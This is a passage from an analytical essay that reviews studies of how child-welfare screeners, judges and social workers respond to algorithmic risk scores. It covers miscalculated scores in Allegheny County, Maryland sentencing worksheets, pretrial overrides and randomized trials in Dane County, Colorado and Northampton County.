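A false mandatory flag is a better test because it clearly changes what the screener is supposed to do. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners sent 66% of flagged reports for investigation, compared with 57% of those flagged by mistake. The researchers inferred that screeners were more willing to override a flag when it was wrong.

The 57% rate for wrongly flagged families is well above the overall rate of about 45%, but it doesn't show that screeners copied the flag. Most errors were small, so many of these families probably had correct placement scores just under the cutoff of 18, and screeners might have sent more than half of them for investigation without any flag. To show copying, researchers would need to know what screeners would have done with the same reports if there had been no flag. They can't find a matching group from before the launch, because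 neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault and work out which earlier reports it would have flagged.

The overall rate also varies between studies, depending on which reports they counted. It was about 45% in the 2020 study, 57% in the 2022 analysis and 43% in Cheng and Chouldechova's data. With only 41 cases, a figure of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points in each direction, so chance alone could explain the difference from either 45% or 66%.

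The drop from 66% to 57% has a similar problem. Families with false flags had less worrying records than families with true ones, so a screener who worked from the file alone would have screened in fewer of the falsely flagged families, even without noticing that the flags were wrong.

The regression in the 2022 analysis is more informative, and it suggests that screeners copied the score's errors. They were more likely to send a wrongly flagged report for investigation than a similar report with a correct score and no flag, by an amount that would raise a 57% chance to about 76%. Investigators were then less likely to find a reason to act, by an amount that would lower a 33% chance to about 12%. Copied errors would produce this pattern of more investigations with less to justify them. Neither result was statistically significant at the strict 1% threshold the researchers had set, and they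 describe the evidence as a hint of automation bias.

The effect, if it is real, may come from screeners avoiding arguments with supervisors rather than from automation bias. Screeners had to persuade a supervisor before closing a flagged report, so a busy one might have sent a family for investigation despite thinking the flag was mistaken. ICE officers faced a similar obstacle when they wanted to release someone against their tool's recommendation.

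### Two and a half years without an alarm

The fault lasted until February 2019, and according to Cheng and Chouldechova the screeners did not know about it. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that they "corrected" the score. They read the file, listened to the caller and often reached a different decision from the one the score indicated. This protected some children from the consequences of a wrong score, but nobody learned from the screeners' disagreements that most of the scores were wrong.

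The county fixed a more obvious fault much faster. For the first four months, the tool displayed a score of 0 for newborns, although the scale starts at 1. The county fixed this by the end of November 2016. Screeners could see that a 0 was an error, but a 13 that should have been a 17 looked like a valid score. They could also explain any disagreement with the score without suspecting a miscalculation, because the county never expected them to follow it in all cases, and a family can need an investigation for reasons that the tool doesn't measure.

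De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether displaying the inputs, as PSA reports do, would have exposed the fault. But they also worry that screeners might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the files, in which case the zeros would have misled them through the summary as well as the score.

### Whether experience mattered

Many of the screeners in the 2020 study had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this might explain their success, and asked whether people who started later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 76 screeners. They classed 11 as senior, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. They classed another 16 as junior, who had handled at least 300 reports but had never worked without the tool. The remaining 49, mostly temporary staff, handled a quarter of the reports.

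All three groups responded to underestimated scores in much the same way. Among unflagged reports, an underestimate raised the screen-in rate by 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for the rest, compared with correctly scored reports with the same displayed score and similar details. The estimates make a difference of more than about six points between senior and junior screeners unlikely.

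There was weak evidence that experience helped with flagged reports. When the score was too high, reports handled by senior screeners were about 5 percentage points less likely to go forward for investigation, while reports handled by the other groups were no less likely to. Senior staff may have been better at persuading supervisors to close a case, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

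Junior screeners generally followed the shown score a little more closely than senior screeners. Each extra point raised their screen-in rate by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners, after the researchers adjusted for the details of the report. Senior screeners also sent more families for investigation at every score. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which may partly explain this higher rate.

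These results make prior training a less convincing explanation for what happened in Allegheny, and access to the records a more convincing one, because every screener had that access. But the junior screeners learned the job in an office where experienced colleagues handled 40% of the reports, so the results might differ at an agency where the entire staff had always worked with the tool.

The follow-up also shows how a miscalculation can distort a study of race. The fault had pushed white families' scores too high more often than Black families' scores. Among families with the same shown score, screeners sent reports about Black children for investigation 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children, a gap that resembles the uneven overriding researchers have found among judges. It shrank to 0.2 points when Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the direction of the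 error. After the county repaired the fault, the gap at the same score was 5.5 points, and it fell to 0.7 when they accounted for the allegations and other details. These results don't rule out racial bias in the process, because bias may affect which allegations people make and what ends up in a family's record.

According to the 2022 analysis, if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated the families with the highest scores shown, it would have screened in 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of others, a gap of 15 points. The screeners actually screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The gap was also 9 points before the county started using the tool, so the screeners kept the tool from widening it but did not narrow it.

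### Maryland's sentencing worksheets

The Maryland evidence concerns a recommended sentence rather than a risk score. In the state's circuit courts, a court professional enters the facts of the case on a worksheet, and the guidelines convert them into a recommendation, which the judge may reject. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, looked for cases where the recommendation did not follow from those facts. The mismatches appeared to be human mistakes, unrelated to what the judge or anyone else later in the process wanted.

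The Maryland study can isolate the effect of an error better than the Allegheny study can. Allegheny's errors fell mainly on families with longer histories, so that study could not cleanly separate the effect of the error from the effect of the history. If a Maryland worksheet error is an accident, two otherwise similar defendants can receive different recommendations, and a difference in their sentences shows the effect of the error. Maryland's errors were not entirely random, since they were rarer for common offences and when the person filling in the worksheet had done more of them, so a fair comparison has to be between defendants with similar offences.

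Incorrectly completed forms produced wrong recommendations, which led to longer or shorter sentences for some defendants in drug and violent-crime cases. This is stronger evidence than anything from Allegheny that people follow miscalculated scores or guidelines.

In violent cases, judges readily followed recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. Bushway and colleagues did not find this asymmetry for property and drug offences, which are simpler and more common.

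Judges may have noticed the harsh mistakes and missed the lenient ones, perhaps because they checked a worksheet more carefully when it called for an unexpectedly long sentence. They would also have behaved this way, without noticing any mistake, if they thought the guidelines for violent crime were too severe in general. In that case, they would have welcomed a low recommendation as official support for a shorter sentence and sentenced below a high one whether or not it was correct. Comparing these cases with correct recommendations of the same length would help to tell the two explanations apart.

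Allegheny's screeners showed the opposite tendency. They were good at resisting errors that made a family look safe but poor at resisting errors that made it look dangerous. In both places, people seem to have resisted errors that conflicted with what they already preferred or feared, which is different from recognising that a number is wrong.

The two systems also differ in which errors a later decision can correct. Parole boards in Maryland offset much of the guidelines' remaining influence, so the net effect on time served appears to have been small. In Allegheny, an investigator can close the case if a screener wrongly sends a family for investigation, but a family wrongly turned away gets no second look unless somebody calls again. If screeners can guard against only one of these errors, it makes sense for them to guard against wrongly turning families away.

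### Why Maryland's errors got through

The screeners' success may depend more on the question they had to answer than on access to the correct facts. Access can't fully explain it, because a Maryland judge also normally knows the facts of a case before passing sentence. A screener makes a yes-or-no decision, and three earlier reports and a jail stay are reasons to say yes whatever the score is. A judge has to choose a length of time, and the facts of a robbery don't point to a particular number of months, so an error in the worksheet is harder to recognise. The error is also easier to adopt, because the worksheet supplies the kind of answer the judge needs.

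Some of the apparent contrast between the two places may also come from how responses were measured. As in the laboratory experiments, a yes-or-no decision can hide an influence that would show up in a numerical answer, so the miscalculated scores could have shifted the Allegheny screeners' judgments somewhat in many cases without changing their decisions.

### Errors that the records share

In both studies, somebody could identify the error by going back to the recorded facts. That is a favourable case for human review. If true risk could be placed on the same scale as the score, the total error in the number on the screen would have two parts:

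shown score − true risk = (shown score − recalculated score) + (recalculated score − true risk)

A risk score can be wrong because the software miscalculated it, as happened in Allegheny, where De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how screeners responded to the miscalculated scores. A score can also be wrong when the software works perfectly, for example because the records contain mistakes or because the outcome the tool predicts differs from the harm people care about. The studies counted a score as correct whenever the software had calculated it properly, however large these other errors were.

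If the county's database attached two old neglect reports to the wrong woman because she shared a name with someone else, her family might get a score of 17. A screener who checked the score against the file, the practice that protected families during the software fault, would find the two reports. The file would seem to support the score, although both were based on the same mistake, and the screener would be more confident in the wrong answer than one who had never checked. A family that has just moved from another state presents the opposite problem, because its file is empty and its low score looks reasonable.

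The call itself offers some protection, because a teacher who has met the mother may mention something that doesn't fit the record. Such information helps with both parts of the error. Screeners did pick up risk beyond the recalculated score, which is mildly encouraging. But much of that extra risk may have been visible in the files, and even good decisions that rely on the files offer no protection when the files are wrong.

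Errors in the predicted outcome are even harder to detect. One of the 2016 models predicted whether somebody would report the child again. If teachers and neighbours report poor families more readily than rich ones for the same behaviour, the model will rate poor families as riskier. An experienced screener could come to the same view after seeing the same families reported year after year. The screener would then agree with the score, the recalculated score would match the one shown, and nothing in the hotline's own data would reveal a problem.

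## Whether judges' overrides are more accurate than the score

In Allegheny County, researchers could recalculate the correct score and compare it with what screeners did. Checking whether a judge was right to override a correctly calculated score is harder, because the test is how the defendant behaves after release, and researchers can't observe that for defendants who are kept in jail.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

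Judges' overrides are hard to compare with the score because researchers can observe how defendants behave on release only if a judge releases them, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 people, and a judge releases 54 of them, 15 of whom miss court or get arrested again. Most of the released group behaved well, which makes the tool look too harsh, but the court's records can't show whether it was also too harsh on the 46 who were detained. The judge may have used private information to pick out the 54 safest people, in which case the tool may have been right about many of the other 46. Or the judge may have chosen more or less at random, in which case the 46 were no riskier than the 54.

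Researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they sometimes assign each one the misconduct rate of released people with the same score, as Stevenson and Doleac did in one of their Virginia simulations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this ignores any information the judge had that the tool lacked. It assumes that this information doesn't help predict misconduct, which is part of what a study of overrides is meant to test.

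### What the judge is trying to achieve

Even researchers who knew every outcome could mistake a judge's values for bad forecasting. For example, they could conclude that the Virginia judges who were lenient with young defendants had misjudged the risk, when the judges may have accepted a higher risk because the defendants were young. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

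Judges may have aims other than reducing the risk that a score predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues say they addressed this problem in 2018 by studying pretrial decisions, where the law gives judges a much narrower aim than it does at sentencing. They also checked whether their results held if judges cared about defendants' jobs or marriages. To address the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for released defendants, they used the court's random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would jail, so the lenient judges' cases show how such people behave when released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers simulated outcomes under a range of assumptions.

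"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" found that stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious and releasing high-risk people when it was minor. In the paper's simulations, an algorithm could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

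Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted and found that at least 20% of the judges still made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where judges made such mistakes would have been an improvement, but whether it should replace all of their decisions depended on how one weighs crime against detention. Neither study tests overrides, because the judges never saw the researchers' algorithms.

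### 62 judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the tool those judges were using. Their study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had been giving judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. The tool scored each person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for people who scored 6 on new arrests, about 16% of cases.

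Judges usually decided before the hearing, using a printed report. It listed the scores, the facts used to calculate them and some facts the tool did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the person was homeless and any concerns from a pretrial officer. The hearing took place over video, generally lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. The researchers collected the reports, so they could see most of what each judge knew.

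Judges detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The tool still influenced their decisions, since the release rate dropped by about 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

Comparing judges' misconduct rates directly would favour the strictest judges, since someone who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

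effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The judge's misconduct rate and the tool's both cover only released defendants. In an invented example, a judge sees 1,000 people and releases 840, of whom 136 miss court or get arrested again, for a misconduct rate of 16.2%. If the court had instead released the 840 people with the lowest risk scores, and 116 of them had misbehaved, the tool's rate would be 13.8%. The judge's discretion would then have raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, with 20 more people misbehaving.

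The figure of 116 is hard to obtain because the judge jailed some of those 840 people, so the researchers estimated it from other judges' cases. The court ran day and night with judges on a rota, so among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determined who got which judge. For people with scores low enough for the tool to recommend release, the study estimated a misconduct rate of 13.8% if a judge released everyone. A made-up example shows the method. If judges who release 80% of this group see a misconduct rate of 12.6%, and judges who release 90% see 13.2%, extending that line to 100% gives 13.8%.

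The straight line is an assumption, but it matters less because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Without the comparison between judges, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all or none of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released.

### Most overrides made decisions worse

Judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average (standard error 0.5), an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% and 10% figures in the abstract of the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

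Nearly 70% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 40% to 97%. To do worse than random, a judge has to override the tool for the wrong people, because a judge who followed its ranking in most cases and tossed a coin in the rest would still do better than random release.

Taken at face value, the study's figures also imply that the defendants who stayed in jail were less likely to misbehave than those who were released. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released everyone. Judges released 83%, and 15.9% of those misbehaved. In a group of 1,000 defendants, 147 would misbehave if everyone were released, and 132 of them would be among the 830 whom judges released. That leaves 15 among the 170 in jail, a rate of about 9%. But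 because the 14.7% is uncertain, the true rate for the jailed group could be anywhere from zero to about 20%, so judges may instead have been jailing people of roughly average risk.

Unpaid bail explains some of this. The study counts people as detained if they stayed in jail, whether the judge refused release or set bail they couldn't pay. A judge who set modest bail and expected the defendant to go home could therefore be recorded as making a harsh override.

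Judges may also do worse than the tool because they have aims other than preventing misconduct. The law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but New York's judges also work under a narrow law and do not seem to follow it closely. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

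The less accurate judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial equality either. Among defendants equally likely to misbehave, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the tool would have produced, and these tended to be the more accurate judges. The checks can't rule out every other motive, but most judges would have to share any remaining motive, and it would have to affect all these groups similarly.

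### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others. They also released people at almost the same rate at each score and reacted to the cutoff in the same way. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and a past job as a prosecutor made no clear difference to whether a judge was in the better group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one result that strong could be chance.

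The better group was also loosely defined. Estimates for individual judges were noisy, so the researchers called a judge "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the tool, and some of these judges probably did do worse. But luck did not explain all the differences between judges. Among the 54 judges with enough cases to split in two, those whose first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point higher than other judges', relative to the tool, had a rate about 0.7 points higher in the second half.

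To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them, and the others did worse than theirs. (Kleinberg and colleagues had similarly found that a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did more to reduce crime than the judges did.) The results from Angelova and colleagues suggest that both groups used the recorded facts in the same way, and that private information helped the better judges and misled the others.

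The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people about whom a pretrial officer had recorded a specific concern, even though both facts predicted misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. Some judges heard the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The researchers read this as overreaction to a vivid case. It could equally be fear of blame, if hearing about someone else's disastrous release reminds judges that one of their own could damage their career.

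NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, describes a survey in which the judges rated how much different factors mattered to them. The weaker judges appeared to give more importance to demographic factors, including race, while the better ones paid more attention to drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail.

Their decisions fit those answers. At the same score, the weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. The better judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will look better at choosing whom to release, even if the judge chooses no better than others. The study can't fully separate the judges' skill at prediction from the effects of the conditions they set.

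*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what judges' private information consists of. It analysed 22,361 bail decisions made by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, from 2020 to 2025. Short rules based on facts such as age, past warrants and pending cases reproduced most decisions, though the rules varied by magistrate. Depending on the magistrate, 2% to 33% of decisions didn't fit any of the rules that described that magistrate well.

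Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of these odd decisions. Every one involved a data-entry or form error, charges in another county or a detail of the case that the database left out. This is encouraging, because human reviewers are supposed to notice mistakes in the record. But someone looking for an unusual detail in a bail file will often find one, and without data on what the defendants did next, the researchers can't say whether these decisions were wise.

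### Copying earns a score of zero

A judge who copied the tool's ranking exactly would score zero on Angelova and colleagues' measure, because the judge would release the same people as the tool and repeat all of its errors. A judge who corrected 20 of the tool's mistakes and made 20 new ones would also score zero.

The measure therefore can't detect anchoring. If seeing the score pulled a judge toward it, the result would move closer to zero, which would count as an improvement for most of these judges. The study also can't show how the judges would have decided without the tool, since all of them had it.

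Decisions that follow the tool's ranking add nothing to the 2.4 points of extra misconduct, so the increase must come from decisions where judges departed from the ranking. In this court, those departures did more harm than good.

### Showing the score at random

Imai and colleagues randomized which cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, came with a printout of the PSA, so their trial can show what the tool changed. The researchers call the officials who made these decisions judges, but they were court commissioners, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

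The published results cover 1,891 people from the trial's first year, each followed for 12 months. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a final report for the county. But the analysis of errors that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in September 2025 still uses the interim data, which cover about 40% of the cases enrolled.

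Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A judge could require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or give a signature bond to someone who went on to misbehave. The first kind can't be observed directly because of selective labels, but randomization makes it possible to measure how showing judges the PSA changes its frequency, without identifying the people affected. The share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both halves of the trial, so if showing the PSA leads judges to give signature bonds to two more of these people in every hundred, it must also lead them to require bail from two fewer.

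The counts in Imai and colleagues' earlier paper illustrate the method, although the researchers later updated the data slightly. Without the printout, judges gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people, and 211 of the 705 had a new arrest or citation. With it, they gave signature bonds to 705 of 948 people, and 202 of the 705 had a new arrest or citation. Missed arrests fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of all cases. Correct signature bonds rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so needless bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points as well. In total, errors fell by roughly 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction. The change was not significant in the published analysis either.

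Judges gave out exactly the same number of signature bonds in both halves, but seeing the printout changed which defendants got some of them. When the PSA recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 43% of cases if they couldn't see the recommendation and 52% if they could. When it recommended a signature bond, they imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. These shifts produced the 5.6-point rise in agreement with the PSA.

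Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA automatically. The trial didn't test this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Across that range, the county would have required bail from more people who didn't need it than the judges did. There was no clear difference in missed misconduct.

Whether judges or the tool do better depends on how bad each error is considered to be. For new arrests, the published analysis favours judges acting alone if one needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed arrest. Below that ratio, the result is unclear. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 1/100 to 100. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024. It recommended even more needless bail than the judges imposed, though this is weak evidence about current models.

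### How both studies can be right

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the tool in their study, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges made fewer needless bail decisions than the tool in theirs. Where each comparison put the cutoff may largely explain the difference.

In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of people, but judges who couldn't see the recommendation imposed it on 25%. A rule that requires bail from so many more people will usually include more who don't need it, even if it ranks risk well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed.

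The same tool can lose the first kind of comparison and win the second. In a made-up example of this, 250 out of 1,000 people would be arrested again if released on a signature bond.

| | People required to pay bail | Needless bail | Missed arrests | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 170 | 170 | 340 |
| Tool at its own cutoff | 360 | 240 | 130 | 370 |
| Tool with its cutoff moved to match the judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |

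At the cutoff officials set, the tool makes 30 more errors than the judge. If the cutoff were raised so that the tool required bail from as many people as the judge does, it would make 20 fewer errors than the judge. The tool ranks people slightly better than the judge does, but its cutoff is too low.

The PSA may not fit this pattern, because it may have been worse than Dane County's judges at ranking people as well as harsher. The published results don't settle this. Applying the same method to a version of the PSA that recommends bail for only 25% of people could test it.

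The judges also had different information. In Dane County they read a police officer's account and could hear from lawyers on both sides, while in the mid-Atlantic city they usually decided from a printed report. Private information may be more useful when somebody in the room can challenge it. The studies also looked at different outcomes, one at who was required to pay bail and the other at who stayed in jail.

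The finding that showing judges the PSA had little effect on errors is also consistent with the mid-Atlantic results. If the printout changes decisions in about 5.6 of every 100 cases, and the tool is right in 60% of those, the error rate falls by only about 1 percentage point. The trial was too small to reliably detect even a change of 2.4 points, the average effect in the mid-Atlantic study, although that study measured something different.

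### Do small effects rule out over-reliance?

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on scores. They cite the null result from Dane County and the score's fading influence in Virginia, and say these findings should ease fears about automation bias.

Judges in both studies often overrode the recommendation, so they don't routinely defer to it. But the score's low average influence on their decisions doesn't show what they do when the score is wrong.

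Taken at face value, the Dane County result implies that judges copied some of the recommendation's errors. A judge has two options, so switching to the recommended one fixes an error if the recommendation is right and creates one if it is wrong. With the printout, judges agreed with the recommendation in 5.6 more cases per 100. If the total number of errors stayed the same, they fixed about 2.8 errors and copied about 2.8. If errors instead fell by the raw 1.7 points, they fixed roughly 3.6 and copied 2. The data are noisy enough that the true number copied could be zero or more than 5.

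Most of these copied errors probably wouldn't be automation bias, because the judge would have had no way to spot them in advance. In one Dane County hearing that PBS Wisconsin reported, a prosecutor's intern wanted $300 in cash bail for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date, and the man's lawyer wanted a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond. Using the score to break a tie is reasonable, even though it will sometimes mean copying a mistake.

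Cases in which a judge could have seen that the score was wrong may be too rare to noticeably affect an average. Suppose clerks had entered a record incorrectly in 2% of cases, or about 19 of the 948 in which judges saw the PSA, and each mistake had reversed the recommendation. The judges' error rate would have been at most 2 percentage points higher if they had followed all 19 mistaken recommendations than if they had caught every mistake. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the trial's results would have looked much the same either way.

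The decline in Virginia doesn't settle the question either, because judges may consult a score less often over time and still fail to check it when they do consult it.

Better evidence comes from cases where researchers know the number was wrong, such as a Maryland study in which mistaken worksheets swayed some sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite that study as evidence that judges are prone to anchoring, but don't mention it when they conclude that over-reliance isn't a problem.

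## What happened in child protection when workers were given a score

The Dane County trial was too small to show whether seeing a score makes decisions more accurate. Two randomized trials in child protection, one in Colorado and one in Pennsylvania, each covered more than twice as many cases. In both, children did better on at least one measure when staff could see a score, but the staff seem to have used it differently.

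### A trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) describe a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed the latest reports to the county's hotline. For each family, the team heard the allegation, looked up past records and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. Teams investigated about 30% of the families.

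The researchers randomly chose the households for which teams could see a risk score. The score ran from 1 to 20, came with no recommendation, and predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of placement, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 1 meant less than 0.5%. The tool used past records, nearly all of which the workers could look up, but not the new allegation. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

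Grimon and Mills then followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer admissions for injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Allowing for chance, the true effect could range from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2% (p = 0.068). An earlier version of the paper reported a fall of 29%.

They also built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the score (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and children who did not.

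Much of this effect may come from a few dozen children. About 1.5% of the control group fell in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with 0.6% of the group with the score. If the groups were equal in size, those shares are roughly 35 and 14 children. These children's index values ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above average. If they averaged about 6, having 20 fewer of them would account for the entire effect.

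Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index or the comparison of extreme cases. A simple count of visits gives a weaker result (13% fewer, p = 0.100). The trial is fairly good evidence that the score helped children, but it leaves a lot of doubt about how much.

In 11% of the cases assigned to the score, the team tried to look it up and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the control group, as expected if the score caused the improvement. But there were only about 250 of them, too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the full trial.

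### Same scores, different families

Teams with the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring families, though that would have been the obvious explanation. An earlier draft reported that teams gave high scores slightly less weight when they could see them, but Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn that result. It came from including 544 children whose cases went to overflow groups that never opened the tool. Without those cases, a family's chance of investigation hardly depended on its score, whether or not the team could see it. The total number of investigations did not change either.

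Teams could still have chosen better among families with the same score. Suppose 100 families have a score of 20, and ten of them include a child in serious danger. A team that has time for 30 investigations and picks roughly at random will reach about three of the ten. If the team gets better at reading the files, it might reach six. It still investigates 30 of the 100 families, so its adherence to the score is the same, but three more children get help.

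Several results suggest that something like this happened. Among families that teams decided not to investigate, children later had less harm on the hospital index if the team had seen the score (by 0.06 standard deviations, p of about 0.07). The county did nothing further for most of these families, so the difference probably reflects which families the teams turned away. Among families that teams sent for investigation, investigators recorded an existing injury for 11% of children in the group with the score and 6% in the control group. Investigators did not see the score, so it could not have prompted them to look harder.

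The change was largest for children with the highest score. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score (the control group) and 0.1 above average when they could (p = 0.070 for the difference). Requiring teams to investigate every child who scored 20 would have helped children in the control group, but it would have added little once teams had the tool.

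A high score also doesn't always justify an investigation. State law allows one only if the allegation would count as abuse or neglect, however troubled the family's past. Social workers had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. As with cash bail in the Utah study, a high predicted risk doesn't mean that an intervention would change much.

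It is less clear how the score helped teams choose. Grimon and Mills searched the teams' notes for words about siblings and custody, and for words about time, such as "new" and "prior". The share of discussions containing each group of words was about 4 percentage points higher when the score was available. They suggest that the score summarized a family's history, which left teams more time to consider what had changed. The benefits came almost entirely from the half of cases in which the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark. Their explanation is plausible, but they chose the word lists themselves, and the differences are small.

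The score may have worked mainly by reminding workers to think about the family's history, whatever number appeared. This is consistent with evidence from Allegheny County, where screeners investigated more high-risk families after the tool arrived, even when faulty software showed scores that were too low. If so, workers can benefit from a score even when it is inaccurate.

Teams that don't treat a high score as a reason to investigate have fewer chances to copy its errors. The trial can't rule out that they copied some, because averages can hide changes in opposite directions. Teams might have investigated a few families because of a misleadingly high score, while deciding for good reasons not to investigate other families with high scores.

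### Teams compared with the score alone

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated exactly the 30% of children with the highest scores. The law would not have allowed this, so they based the estimate on the control group. When the team's decision matched the one this rule would have produced, they took the child's outcome from hospital records. When the team investigated a child outside the top 30%, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been just as well off without an investigation, which favours the score. For children in the top 30% whom the team did not investigate, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation would have helped.

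Even with that favourable assumption, children did slightly better when teams could see the score while deciding, unless an investigation has an implausibly large benefit. The difference could be due to chance. Relying on the score alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, and there is no sign that those groups would have suffered less harm.

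The Colorado teams' results contrast with those of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, most of whom did worse than their tool. Both comparisons held the number of people affected constant, so a difference in cutoffs can't explain the contrast. A more likely reason is that the Colorado teams always had the new allegation, an important fact that they knew the tool lacked. Team members also had to persuade one another. Grimon and Mills think both may have mattered, though they had no individual decision-makers to compare with the teams.

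### Northampton's supervisors

CSDA (2021), the research centre that built the Colorado tool, announced a contract to build one for Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where the child-abuse hotline was taking about 8,000 calls a year. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial in the same county that covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. In the trial, supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score alongside the standard case records.

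Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and little changed for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

Northampton County did more for the children the score ranked highest, while in Colorado the score seems to have redirected attention within each level of risk. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because only 2% of the Colorado children went into foster care, and that trial had little chance of detecting even a 15% change in removals. But Colorado's teams did not investigate more high-scoring families, and those families did not receive more of the other services Grimon and Mills could measure.

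Workers who follow high scores more closely are more likely to repeat the scores' errors. A mistaken high score might lead them to remove a child from a safe home, which is a much more serious error than an unnecessary visit. The fall in later referrals suggests that the extra attention helped on average, but it can't show whether the right children went into foster care.

A fall in referrals is also hard to interpret after a rise in placements. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents, so a teacher or neighbour has less reason to report the parents. Services could raise referrals, because they bring a family into contact with more people whose jobs require them to report suspected abuse. A drop in referrals among children who stayed at home would be more convincing than a drop among all children.

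### Workers who mostly set the score aside

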